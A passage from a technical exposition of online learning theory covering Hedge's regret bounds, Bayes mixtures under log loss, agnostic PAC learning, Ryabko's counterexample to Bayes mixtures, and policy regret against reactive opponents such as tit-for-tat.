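The term $(\ln N)/\eta$ is the cost of not knowing at the start which expert is good, and it is large if the learner reacts slowly. The term $\eta T/8$ is the cost of overreacting to single losses. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at $\eta = \sqrt{8 (\ln N)/T}$, and the bound is then

$$\hat L_T - \min_i L_T(i) \;\leq\; \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2} \ln N}$$

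*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) first proves a bound twice as large using a simpler inequality, and leaves this sharper bound as an exercise.

With 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, the best $\eta$ is about 0.136 and the bound is about 34. Whatever happens, the learner's expected number of losses is at most 34 more than the best expert's, or 3.4% of the rounds. Over a million rounds the bound is 1,073, or about 0.1%. Adding experts raises the bound only slightly, because it depends on the logarithm of their number. Over 1,000 rounds, the bound is 59 with a thousand experts and 83 with a million.

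Hedge can still predict poorly if all the experts do. If the best of the 10 experts is wrong in 450 of the 1,000 rounds, the bound guarantees only that Hedge makes at most 484 mistakes in expectation, while tossing a coin would lead to about 500. With a fixed $\eta$, Hedge also cannot combine mediocre experts into a good one, because its expected loss is never below that of the best expert. This follows from the same total weight, since the average of the factors $e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}$ is at least $e^{-\eta\hat\ell_t}$, so that $N e^{-\eta \hat L_T} \leq W_T \leq N e^{-\eta \min_i L_T(i)}$. In this example, Hedge's expected number of mistakes is therefore between 450 and 484.

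In the coin example, Hedge does about as well as either of its two constant experts. Over 1,000 alternating tosses, the best $\eta$ is 0.074. Before each odd-numbered toss, the two experts have equal weights, so the chance of a mistake is 0.5. After each head, Hedge slightly favours heads, so it is wrong on the next toss with probability 0.519. Hedge's expected number of mistakes is about 509, while the Bayes-optimal agent makes 1,000. If we add an expert that alternates, starting with heads, that expert makes no mistakes and Hedge's expected number of mistakes is at most 23.

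The best $\eta$ depends on the number of rounds, which the learner may not know. The learner can restart in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time with the best $\eta$ for the rounds until the next restart, which multiplies the bound by at most about 3.4. It can also lower $\eta$ gradually. *Online mirror descent and dual averaging* (2020) derives a regret of at most $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ for every $T$ when $\eta_t = 2\sqrt{(\ln N)/t}$. For 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, this bound is 48, compared with 34 for the best fixed $\eta$.

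### How much better a learner could do

Suppose that every loss is 0 or 1, decided by an independent toss of a fair coin. No learner can then expect a total loss other than $T/2$. But the best expert in hindsight will have been lucky. Each expert's total has a mean of $T/2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{T}/2$. The lowest of $N$ such totals is about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations below the mean if there are many experts and far more rounds. The expected regret of every learner is therefore about

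$$\frac{\sqrt T}{2}\,\sqrt{2\ln N} = \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N}$$

Because this regret is an average over random losses, every learner has at least that much regret on some sequence of losses. The lower bound matches Hedge's upper bound, including the constant, which Seldin calls extremely rare.

For small numbers of experts, there is still a gap between the regret that Hedge guarantees and the regret that no algorithm can avoid. If coin tosses set the losses of ten experts, the lowest total loss is on average about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. Any algorithm then has an expected regret of about 24 over 1,000 rounds, while Hedge guarantees at most 34. The exact worst case is known only for up to five experts. By Calder and Drenska's formulas, the best possible guarantee for five experts and 1,000 rounds is about 22, compared with 28 from the Hedge bound.

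The problem is harder with more experts because of the opponent's best strategy. With up to four experts, the opponent should rank them by their record, then toss a coin to decide whether the experts with odd ranks or those with even ranks do well in the next round. Gravin, Peres and Sivan conjectured that this strategy is nearly optimal for any number of experts. It is not exactly optimal for five, where the opponent should set the first and third against the other three. Calder and Drenska proved that with six or more experts, no fixed division of the ranks is optimal in every situation. Calder and Drenska also describe a recent algorithm by Cai and colleagues that does not need to know $T$. As the number of experts $N$ grows, the algorithm's regret at every time $t$ approaches $\sqrt{(t/2) \ln N}$, so for large $N$, not knowing when the game will end adds almost nothing to the learner's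 regret.

Whether the learner sees all the losses matters much more. Suppose each expert recommends one of $K$ actions and the learner sees only the loss of the action it takes. It can divide this loss by the probability with which it chose the action and count the losses of all other actions as zero. These estimates are correct on average, so the learner can use them in Hedge, but they vary more than the real losses. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than $\sqrt{T K \ln(N/K)}$, which an earlier algorithm achieves. The regret is still sublinear, but the learner needs roughly $K$ times as many rounds to reach the same average shortfall as when it sees all the losses.

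### Bayes' rule as an agnostic algorithm

Regret can be much smaller if the predictors assign probabilities and the loss is logarithmic. A predictor that gave the actual outcome probability $q$ has a loss of $-\ln q$, about 0.22 for $q = 0.8$ and 1.61 for $q = 0.2$. The sum of these losses over the rounds is the negative log of the product of the probabilities, so the total log loss of a predictor $\nu$ on a sequence $x_{1:T}$ is $-\ln \nu(x_{1:T})$.

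Let $\xi$ be the Bayes mixture of a countable class of predictors with prior weights $w_\nu$. Then $\xi(x_{1:T}) \geq w_\nu\, \nu(x_{1:T})$ for every $\nu$ in the class. Taking negative logarithms gives

$$-\ln \xi(x_{1:T}) \;\leq\; -\ln \nu(x_{1:T}) + \ln\frac{1}{w_\nu}$$

The mixture's total loss exceeds that of $\nu$ by at most $\ln(1/w_\nu)$, for every sequence and every $T$. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) calls this a fundamental property of Bayesian mixtures. With equal weights on 10 predictors, the regret is at most about 2.3, and for a predictor with a weight of one in a million, it is at most about 13.8. This bound grows only with the logarithm of $1/w_\nu$, whereas in the self-optimizing theorem a weight of one in a million on the true environment multiplied the bound on the agent's shortfall by a million.

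The realizable theory starts from the same inequality, which there relates the mixture to the true environment $\mu$. But the derivation uses only the fact that $\mu$ is in the class, not that it is the true environment, so the inequality holds for every member without assuming realizability. If the true environment lies outside the class, the mixture still does nearly as well as each member, but its predictions may not approach the true probabilities.

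Ryabko (2010), in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction*, studies two problems about the same set of probability distributions. In the realizable case, the data come from one of the distributions, and the goal is to predict them well. In the nonrealizable case, the data can come from any source, and the goal is to predict as well as the best distribution in the set. Under log loss, a Bayes mixture solves both problems when the set is countable, but not for some uncountable sets.

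Bayesian updating is a case of exponential weighting. With logarithmic loss and $\eta = 1$, the factor $e^{-\eta L_T(\nu)}$ equals $\nu(x_{1:T})$, so multiplying it by the prior weight and normalising gives the posterior. *An Identity for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2011) points out that Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm, a general method for combining experts, reduces to Bayes' rule in this case.

Log loss avoids the $\sqrt T$ term in Hedge's bound because the learner can announce the weighted average of the experts' probabilities instead of having to follow a single expert. Its loss in each round is then exactly $-\ln(W_t/W_{t-1})$, without the $\eta^2/8$ that Hoeffding's lemma added to the exponent in every round of Hedge's derivation. Some other losses allow this too. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) states the general regret bound as $(1/\eta)\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is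 the expert's prior weight. For squared error, with forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1, a learner that announces the weighted average forecast can use $\eta = 1/2$. Its regret against the best of 10 equally weighted experts is then at most $2\ln 10$, or about 4.6.

A bound on log loss implies little about other losses, as the coin example shows. Each of the agent's two candidate coins gives a head followed by a tail a probability of $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. The mixture gives the head 0.44 and then the tail 4/11, and the product is also 0.16. After every even number of tosses, the mixture's regret against each coin is therefore zero, yet the agent that bases its guesses on the mixture is always wrong. The mixture meets its guarantee for log loss, but the agent's score depends on its guesses. The same gap appeared in Grünwald and Langford's classification example.

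Hedge avoids this failure by updating more slowly and by randomising. In the Bayesian agent's posterior, each wrong guess by "always heads" divides its weight relative to "always tails" by four, which corresponds to exponential weighting with $\eta = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. Hedge used 0.074, as if the two coins had probabilities of 0.519 and 0.481 for heads. One can read Hedge as a Bayesian that considers every expert barely better than chance and picks one at random according to its posterior weight. Both changes are necessary. If the original agent drew one of its two coins from its posterior and guessed accordingly, it would still be wrong about 66% of the time, and an opponent can always defeat a deterministic guesser, however slowly it updates. Grünwald's learning rate, which reduces the influence of the data on a misspecified Bayesian, is the same $\eta$.

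### Classification from independent examples

In many learning problems the examples arrive in no particular order and the learner has to produce one rule for future use. In classification, it receives $n$ independent labelled examples from an unknown distribution and has a class $\mathcal H$ of classifiers, often called hypotheses. Let $L(h)$ be the probability that $h$ mislabels a new example. An agnostic learner must output a classifier $\hat h$ that satisfies

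$$L(\hat h) \;\leq\; \min_{h \in \mathcal H} L(h) + \varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$, for every distribution of examples. This is agnostic PAC learning, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Haussler developed the framework in 1992, and Kearns, Schapire and Sellie introduced the word "agnostic" for it around the same time. Valiant's original PAC model from 1984 had assumed that some classifier in $\mathcal H$ makes no mistakes. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, takes the agnostic definition as a model for learning policies.

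The standard method is empirical risk minimisation, which outputs the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the examples. For a finite class it works if every classifier's observed error rate is within $\varepsilon/2$ of its true one. The winner then looks at least as good as the best classifier, and each of the two can be misjudged by at most $\varepsilon/2$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a given classifier's error rate is off by more than $\varepsilon/2$ is at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. Adding this up over the class shows that

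$$n \;\geq\; \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$$

examples are enough. If some classifier is perfect, the learner can discard every classifier that makes a mistake. One with a true error rate above $\varepsilon$ survives $n$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$ examples are enough.

With 1,000 hypotheses, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, these formulas give about 8,480 examples for the agnostic case and 199 for the realizable one. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ they give about 212,000 and 991. The agnostic learner needs more examples because it may have to compare two imperfect classifiers, whereas in the realizable case a single mistake rules a classifier out. Telling an error rate of 30% from one of 29% takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

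For infinite classes, the VC dimension takes the place of $\ln|\mathcal H|$. This is the largest number $d$ of inputs to which the class can assign labels in all $2^d$ ways. The two cases are the ends of a scale that depends on $L^*$, the lowest error rate in the class. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner whose error rate exceeds $L^*$ by at most a constant times

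$$\sqrt{\frac{L^*\,(d + \ln(1/\delta))}{n}} + \frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

The excess falls like $1/n$ when $L^*$ is zero and like $1/\sqrt n$ when $L^*$ is large. No learner can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor, and empirical risk minimisation comes within a logarithmic factor of it. The constant in the theorem is 200 million, so the result establishes how the error scales but doesn't give a usable sample size.

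Many of the extra examples that agnostic learning needs might be due to noisy labels rather than to the lack of a true classifier in the class. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, separate the two causes by assuming that every input has one fixed label, assigned by a rule that may lie outside the class. The number of examples needed then depends on the diameter $K$ of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its classifiers disagree. If $K$ is infinite, the learner still needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, because labels from a complicated rule can look like coin tosses when inputs rarely recur. If $K$ is finite, the learner can memorise the labels it has seen and use empirical risk minimisation for the rest. For a fixed VC dimension and $\delta$, it then needs about $K^{1/3}/\varepsilon$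 examples, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $K/\varepsilon$ in the earlier bound. Memorising also keeps the regret at most of order $K$ when examples arrive one at a time in an arbitrary order, however many rounds there are.

Agnostic classification makes no assumption about how the labels relate to the hypothesis class, but it does assume that past and future examples are independent draws from one distribution. Without some link between past and future, a classifier's past accuracy would not be evidence of its future accuracy. Realizability, the assumption that some hypothesis in the class is perfect, can provide that link instead. If the class has 1,000 hypotheses, the learner can predict with the majority of those that have not yet made a mistake. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes on any sequence, even if an opponent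 chooses the examples. If neither assumption holds, empirical risk minimisation amounts to following whichever hypothesis has made the fewest mistakes so far, and an opponent can make the learner's prediction wrong in every round.

Hedge needs neither assumption, and for finite classes it loses little without them. Its average regret per round is at most $\sqrt{(\ln N)/(2T)}$, the same bound that Hoeffding's lemma gives on the expected excess error of empirical risk minimisation on $T$ independent examples. For infinite classes, however, regret on arbitrary sequences depends on the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an opponent can force on a deterministic learner even when some member of the class is perfect. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) derives a lower bound on regret of $\frac14\sqrt{DT}$ for a class of Littlestone dimension $D$. Rules that label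 a number 1 if it exceeds some threshold have a VC dimension of one, so they are easy to learn from independent examples. But an opponent can keep choosing numbers between those already labelled 0 and those labelled 1, so the rules' Littlestone dimension is infinite and no learner has sublinear regret against them on every sequence.

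## A class of predictors that no Bayes mixture can combine

Under log loss, a Bayes mixture over a countable class has bounded regret against each member on any data sequence. But Ryabko (2016) proved in *Things Bayes can't do* that for some uncountable classes, every Bayes mixture has linear regret even though another predictor has sublinear regret. The proof gives one example of such a class, which also shows how another predictor can keep regret low.

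### Three forms of the prediction problem

Any predictor can also serve as a source of data, since both give the probability of each next symbol after any past. Ryabko measures a predictor's error by its expected log loss minus that of a predictor that knows the source. The subtracted term is the same for every predictor, so it does not affect regret. In the realizable case the source belongs to the class, while in the non-realizable case it is arbitrary and the goal is sublinear regret. In a middle case, the source may lie outside the class, but the average error of some predictor in the class goes to zero on it. The goal is then to find a predictor whose average error also goes to zero.

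Ryabko illustrates the difference with Markov chains. A forecaster may believe that the data come from a Markov chain, or only that some Markov chain predicts them well. A forecaster who believes neither may still want to predict as well as the best Markov chain.

For sources with finite memory, suitable mixtures solve all three problems. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2020) shows that for stationary sources, whose statistics do not change over time, a mixture solves the realizable problem but no predictor solves the other two. In the counterexample, by contrast, some predictor solves the non-realizable problem for a class, but no mixture over that class does.

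### One comparator for each typical sequence

Suppose a coin lands 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 with probability 2/3. A predictor that always gives these probabilities has a log loss of about 1.58 bits on each 1 and 0.58 bits on each 0. If a third of the symbols are 1s, its average loss is the coin's binary entropy, about 0.92 bits per symbol. A sequence is typical here if its frequency of 1s converges to 1/3 (Ryabko also requires a certain speed of convergence). The coin produces a typical sequence with probability one.

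The class has one comparator $\mu_x$ for each typical sequence $x$. The alphabet includes an extra symbol, 2, which the coin never produces. The comparator gives the coin's probabilities as long as the data agree with $x$, and after the first disagreement it predicts 2 with certainty forever. Its loss on $x$ is 0.92 bits per symbol, the same as the coin's, but on any other typical sequence it eventually gives probability zero to a symbol that occurs, so its loss is infinite.

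The coin predictor is not in the class, but a forecaster can still use it. Ryabko's good predictor is a mixture with equal weights on the coin, uniform guessing over the three symbols, and a further mixture over all sequences that are all 2s from some point on. It needs the last component because some comparators predict those sequences perfectly. Its total regret on a typical sequence is at most $\log_2 3$ (about 1.58 bits), and its regret is sublinear for every source.

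Now let $\varphi$ be any Bayes mixture over the class, with prior $W$, and let the data be a typical sequence $x$. After $T$ rounds, only comparators whose own sequences agree with $x$ in the first $T-1$ rounds still give the data positive probability. Each of these gives the data the coin's probability $\beta(x_{1:T})$, so

$$\varphi(x_{1:T}) = \beta(x_{1:T})\; W(x_{<T})$$

where $W(x_{<T})$ is the total prior weight of the comparators whose sequences begin with $x_1, \dots, x_{T-1}$. The mixture's loss is therefore

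$$-\log_2 \beta(x_{1:T}) \;-\; \log_2 W(x_{<T})$$

The first term is the loss of $\mu_x$, about $0.92T$ bits, and the second is the mixture's regret. A prior can make the regret small for a few sequences, but not for most. The prior is a probability distribution over sequences, so it is also a predictor, and no predictor of the coin's tosses has an expected loss below 0.92 bits per toss. Averaged over sequences that the coin produces, the regret is therefore at least $0.92(T-1)$ bits. Each term adds about 0.92 bits per symbol to the mixture's loss, the first because $\mu_x$ treats its own sequence as random, and the second because the prior has to be spread over so many sequences.

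| Predictor | Loss on typical sequences, in bits per symbol |
|---|---|
| Ryabko's good predictor | 0.92 |
| The comparator for the sequence that occurs | 0.92 |
| Uniform guessing over three symbols | 1.58 |
| Any mixture over the class, on average | at least 1.84 |

Regret is still linear without the zero probabilities. Ryabko also describes a variant in which every comparator is an equal mixture of the original one and uniform guessing, so every finite sequence has positive probability. The total loss of a mixture over this class is at most one bit more than that of uniform guessing, but on most typical sequences the mixture does no better per symbol than uniform guessing. Its regret is then about 0.67 bits per symbol.

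### Why low regret is possible

The class is uncountable, but on any sequence of $T$ symbols its members behave in at most $T$ different ways. Each member gives the coin's probabilities for the first $m$ rounds, with $m$ between 1 and $T$, and then predicts 2s. A mixture with equal weights on these $T$ patterns has regret of at most $\log_2 T$ on every sequence. Over 1,000 rounds that is about 10 bits, compared with an average of at least 917 bits for any mixture over the original class. A prior over the original class has to divide its weight among an enormous number of sequences, even though a member's predictions on the actual data depend only on when its sequence first differs from the data.

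A formula by Shtarkov shows that $\log_2 T$ is the smallest regret that any predictor can guarantee here. As Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025) state it in *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy*, the best guarantee for a class $\mathcal{C}$ over $T$ rounds is

$$\log_2 \sum_{x_{1:T}} \;\sup_{\mu \in \mathcal{C}} \mu(x_{1:T})$$

For Ryabko's class the sum equals $T$. The predictor that achieves the bound is normalized maximum likelihood. It takes the highest probability that any comparator gives to each sequence and rescales these values to sum to one. It needs no prior, and for this class it is the equal mixture of the $T$ patterns.

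Ryabko argues that the failure is not specific to Bayes' rule. Minimum description length and the usual expert algorithms also penalise each comparator for being one of many, and here the comparators' probabilities are already too low to allow for a penalty. His conclusion that one has to look "somewhere completely outside of C" seems too strong. Normalized maximum likelihood lies outside the class and its mixtures, but its definition uses only the comparators' own probabilities. It requires $T$ in advance, but if $T is unknown, one can mix the versions for all possible $T$ with weights proportional to $1/T^2$. The regret after 1,000 rounds is then at most about 31 bits. Computation is the greater difficulty, because the formula sums over all sequences of length $T$.

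Jia and colleagues give a more general condition under which low regret is possible. They count how many predictors it takes to approximate every member of a class to within $\varepsilon$ on every sequence, where the approximating predictor may depend on the sequence. If the logarithm of this number grows like $\varepsilon^{-p}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the best possible regret is sublinear. Up to logarithmic factors, it is at most of order $T^{p/(p+2)}$ for $p \leq 2$ and $T^{(p-1)/p}$ for larger $p$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For renewal processes, where independent random waiting times separate the events, the best regret is of order $\sqrt T$, but the number of predictors needed is too large for the bound to show this.

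### Where mixtures are enough

If the data come from one of Ryabko's comparators, a suitable mixture over the class predicts well. The source $\mu_x$ outputs coin tosses until one disagrees with $x$, and then outputs only 2s. The probability that it still follows $x$ after $T$ rounds is about $2^{-0.92T}$, and the mixture quickly learns to predict the 2s. The sequences on which mixtures do badly have probability zero under every member of the class.

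This is an instance of a general result. Ryabko proved in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) that in the realizable case some mixture of countably many members achieves the best possible worst-case average error, however large the class. *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (Ryabko, 2018) added a bound for every number of rounds. For any class $\mathcal{C}$ and any predictor $\rho$, some mixture $\nu$ over $\mathcal{C}$ satisfies

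$$L_n(\mu, \nu) \;\leq\; L_n(\mu, \rho) + 8\log_2 n + O(\log\log n)$$

for every source $\mu$ in $\mathcal{C}$ and every $n$, where $L_n$ is the expected total error over $n$ rounds. For a million symbols, the main term is about 160 bits.

The proof chooses the members of the mixture one at a time. Suppose some sources in $\mathcal{C}$ give certain sequences of length $n$ about $2^{an}$ times as much probability as $\rho$ does. At each step, the proof picks the source whose sequences add the most $\rho$-probability to those already covered. After $l$ choices, no remaining source can add more than about $1/l$. For any source $\mu$ in $\mathcal{C}$, the uncovered sequences therefore have $\mu$-probability at most about $2^{an}/l$, which is negligible once $l$ is somewhat larger than $2^{an}$. Dividing the prior among that many sources adds about $an$ bits to the mixture's log loss, but on the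 covered sequences the chosen sources have about $an$ bits less log loss than $\rho$, so the two cancel apart from logarithmic terms.

The argument leaves out sequences that are improbable under $\mu$, which is safe only if $\mu$ produces the data. In the counterexample, $\mu_x$ assigns the first $T$ symbols of $x$ a probability of about $2^{-0.92T}$, so the construction may leave out the sequence that occurs.

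Even in the realizable case, the theorem shows only that some prior works. Suppose the source produces only 0s, and the $k$-th member of a mixture produces $k$ 0s followed by 1s forever. Over 1,000 rounds, the mixture's total loss is about 11 bits with weights proportional to $1/k^2$, but 999 bits with weights $2^{-k}$. The proof builds a good prior from a predictor $\rho$ that is already good, and Ryabko leaves open how to find such a prior from the class alone. He also proves that no constant can replace the logarithmic term for every class.

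In the middle case, too, if any predictor solves the problem, some countable mixture over the class does. This result is asymptotic and gives no rate. It is consistent with the counterexample because even the best comparator's average error stays at 0.92 bits on a typical sequence, so in the middle case the predictor has no requirement to meet on such sequences.

### Ryabko's argument for larger classes

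Ryabko concludes that it is better to choose a class large enough to contain the true source, even if that makes the best achievable error positive, because if the class omits the true source, every combination of its members may be useless. The modeller can represent whatever they do not understand as an arbitrary sequence. For example, the class might contain every source that behaves like a biased coin whose bias changes occasionally, at arbitrary times.

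The counterexample supports this advice. Suppose we add to the class, for every typical sequence, a source that produces it with certainty. For each length $n = 2, 4, 8, \dots$, a mixture can include one of these sources for each typical beginning of that length, with equal weights within each length. There are about $2^{0.92n}$ such beginnings, so the mixture loses about 0.92 bits per symbol on any typical sequence. The second loss of 0.92 bits disappears because each added source gives its own sequence probability one, so the mixture does as well per symbol as the good predictor.

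But this works only because we knew the data would be typical. If we knew only that they consisted of 0s and 1s, a class certain to contain the truth would have to include every binary sequence. The best worst-case guarantee for that class is one bit per symbol, which a predictor can achieve by ignoring the data and always giving each symbol probability one half. A regret guarantee is still informative here, because it implies a lower loss whenever some comparator has one. Ryabko grants that enlarging the class may make modelling harder, and *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* exempts cases where one already knows an optimal predictor of another form. His own example is such a case, since the coin predictor is easy to find.

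It is also unclear how often the problem arises in practice. Every class of computable predictors is countable, and many uncountable families, such as the finite-memory sources, have a countable subset that approximates every member closely enough. Ryabko's class has no such subset, and most of its comparators are incomputable. If we keep only the comparators with computable typical sequences, a mixture has bounded regret against each of them.

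However, the bound depends on the comparator, and the averaging argument still applies at every fixed $T$. Any finite string of 0s and 1s is the beginning of some computable typical sequence, so for each $T$ a mixture over the countable class still has an average regret of at least $0.92(T-1)$ bits against the best comparator for those $T$ rounds. When the class is restricted to computable comparators, the average regret against any fixed comparator eventually vanishes, but no single number of rounds is enough for all of them.

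Low regret against a class is therefore not the same as Bayes-optimality for some prior over that class. Ryabko's good predictor is itself a Bayes mixture over the coin, uniform guessing and the sequences that end in 2s, but its prior gives no weight to any of the comparators. Calling a predictor Bayesian means little unless we say which class its prior covers, because every predictor is trivially a Bayes mixture over a class that contains only itself.

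## Opponents that react to the agent

A bargaining partner, a market or a chess opponent may respond to what the agent does, so a different policy could have led to different responses. External regret does not account for this, so an agent can have no external regret and still do far worse than it would have with a simple alternative policy.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses 0 and the cooperator loses 3. The agent plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round, then copies the agent's previous move.

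An agent that always defects loses nothing in the first round and 2 in each of the other 99, for a total of 198. External regret is calculated with the opponent's moves fixed as they occurred, in this case one cooperation followed by 99 defections. Against those moves, "always cooperate" would have lost $1 + 99 \times 3 = 298$. The agent did better than the only other constant strategy, so its external regret is zero.

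An agent that always cooperates loses only 100 over the 100 rounds, because tit-for-tat also cooperates in every round. If those 100 cooperations were fixed, "always defect" would have lost nothing. The agent's external regret is therefore 100, the highest possible in this game.

Policy regret reverses the ranking. It compares the agent's loss with the loss each constant strategy would have had if played from the start, with tit-for-tat responding to it. Always defecting loses 198 and always cooperating loses 100, so the agent that always defects has a policy regret of 98 and the one that always cooperates has none.

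External regret and policy regret conflict however the agent plays this game. Whatever tit-for-tat does in a given round, the agent's loss is exactly 1 lower if it defects than if it cooperates, so its external regret equals the number of times it cooperates. But each defection also adds 2 to its loss in the next round. An agent that cooperates $k$ times therefore has a total loss of $200 - k$ if it cooperates in the last round and $198 - k$ if it defects there. Its external regret and policy regret add up to 100 in the first case and 98 in the second.

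| Agent's strategy | Loss | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 198 | 0 | 98 |
| Hedge | about 195 | about 3 | about 95 |
| Alternate, starting with cooperation | 148 | 50 | 48 |
| Always cooperate | 100 | 100 | 0 |

With the best learning rate for 100 rounds, Hedge soon learns to defect and cooperates only about three times on average. It meets its external-regret guarantee but loses nearly twice as much as it had to. Unlike external regret, a policy's value in an environment includes the environment's reactions, so a Bayes-optimal agent with tit-for-tat in its model class can discover that cooperating leads to lower loss.

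Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that the external benchmark describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the agent's real moves while the agent secretly plays others. An algorithm can reduce its external regret either by lowering its own loss or by raising the losses of its comparators. Constant defection provokes tit-for-tat into defecting, which raises the loss that the benchmark assigns to cooperation.

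### Policy regret and its limits

Write $L_T(x)$ for the total loss of an action sequence $x$ over $T$ rounds, with the opponent reacting to $x$ from the start. If $X$ is the agent's own sequence, which may be random, Arora, Dekel and Tewari's policy regret against a set $\mathcal{C}_T$ of sequences is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_T(X)\big] - \min_{y \in \mathcal{C}_T} L_T(y)$$

The set $\mathcal{C}_T$ usually contains only the constant sequences, which repeat one action throughout. Even with a class this small, no agent can guarantee sublinear policy regret if there are no limits on how the opponent can react.

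The proof uses an opponent that reacts only to the agent's first action. The agent plays some action $y$ in round 1 with probability $p > 0$. The opponent sets the loss in round 1 to zero. From round 2 on, the loss is 1 in every round if the agent's first action was $y$ and 0 otherwise. The agent's expected loss is therefore $p(T-1)$. Always playing any other action would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is also $p(T-1)$.

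With two actions, the agent's likelier first action has a probability $p$ of at least one half, so over 1,000 rounds the opponent can force a policy regret of at least 499.5. Randomising protected Hedge against an opponent who could foresee its guesses, but here it only spreads the risk over the possible first actions. Learning does not help either, because by the time the agent sees a loss of 1, it can no longer change its later losses.

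External regret is zero in this example because the current action never affects the current loss. The agent also can't detect a mistake from its records, because after playing $y$ it sees a loss of 1 in every round, just as it would if every action always had a loss of 1. With full feedback, an agent can calculate its external regret from what it has seen, but its policy regret depends on how the opponent would have reacted to other actions.

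An opponent can also exploit one particular algorithm without punishing any fixed action. Arora, Dekel and Tewari consider EXP3, a version of Hedge for agents that see only their own losses. Their opponent simulates EXP3 and sets the loss of each action equal to the probability that EXP3 would give it. EXP3 drifts towards choosing uniformly among the $k$ actions, so it loses about $1/k$ per round. If the agent instead repeated one action, the simulated EXP3 would give that action less and less probability, and the agent's loss per round would go to zero.

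### Opponents with bounded memory

The opponent in the impossibility proof never forgets the first move. A more limited opponent has memory $m$, meaning that the loss in each round depends only on the agent's current and previous $m$ actions. Tit-for-tat has memory 1, and an opponent who ignores the agent has memory 0.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari show how to turn an algorithm with low external regret into one with low policy regret against such opponents. The conversion groups the rounds into mini-batches:

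1. Choose a batch length $\tau$ greater than $m$ and divide the $T$ rounds into batches of that length.
2. At the start of each batch, ask the original algorithm for an action and play it throughout the batch.
3. At the end of the batch, give the original algorithm the average loss over the batch, as if the whole batch had been a single round.

This works because, after the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the opponent remembers only the action now in use. The loss is then exactly what it would have been if the agent had played that action from the beginning, so the comparators in external and policy regret can differ only in the first $m$ rounds of each batch.

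If the original algorithm has external regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

$$\tau\, R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

The first term arises because the original algorithm makes one decision per batch, so each unit of its regret represents $\tau$ real rounds. The second term allows for a difference of $m$ in each of the $T/\tau$ batches, and the third covers an incomplete final batch. The original algorithm's bound must hold against opponents that react to its previous choice, because the first rounds of a batch still depend on the choice made for the batch before. If the agent knows $m$, it can discard the losses from those rounds, and a bound against non-reactive opponents is then enough.

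Longer batches make the second term smaller but leave fewer decisions to learn from. EXP3 has external regret of order $\sqrt J$, so the first term is of order $\sqrt{T\tau}$, and the two terms have the same order when $\tau$ is of order $T^{1/3}$. The policy regret is then of order $T^{2/3}$. In general, external regret of order $J^q$ becomes policy regret of order $T^{1/(2-q)}$.

Batches of ten rounds are long enough to solve the problem against tit-for-tat. The agent's loss from a batch of cooperation is 10 if it cooperated in the previous batch and 12 if it defected. Its loss from a batch of defection is 18 after cooperation and 20 after defection. Cooperation is better whatever the agent did before, so the batched learner cooperates, even though it uses the same learning rule that led Hedge to defect.

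However, the guarantee takes effect slowly. Over a million rounds with two actions, losses between 0 and 1, and an opponent with memory 1, EXP3's external regret is at most about 3,100. With the best batch length, about 74 rounds, the batched version's policy regret is at most about 40,400, or about 0.04 per round.

The idea of keeping a choice long enough for the environment to settle is old, and it also underlies an algorithm that gives experts control for increasingly long periods. In 2002, Merhav and colleagues obtained the rate $T^{2/3}$ for learners that see the losses of all actions. The batching method extended this result to learners that see only the loss of the action they chose, and to comparators that change their action a fixed number of times.

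### The cost of switching

No method can improve on batching's $T^{2/3}$ rate by more than logarithmic factors when the agent sees only its own losses. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved this in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, using an opponent that barely reacts to the agent. The opponent fixes all the losses in advance, then adds 1 to the loss whenever the agent changes its action. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) places such an opponent one step above those that ignore the agent's past actions. The opponent has a memory of 1, since the added loss depends only on the agent's current and previous actions.

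In the construction, one of $k$ actions is always better than the others by a small amount $\varepsilon$. All the losses also share a larger random fluctuation, so an agent that sees a low loss cannot tell whether it chose the better action or the fluctuation happened to be low. The hard part is choosing a fluctuation that forces the agent to switch actions often to find the better one.

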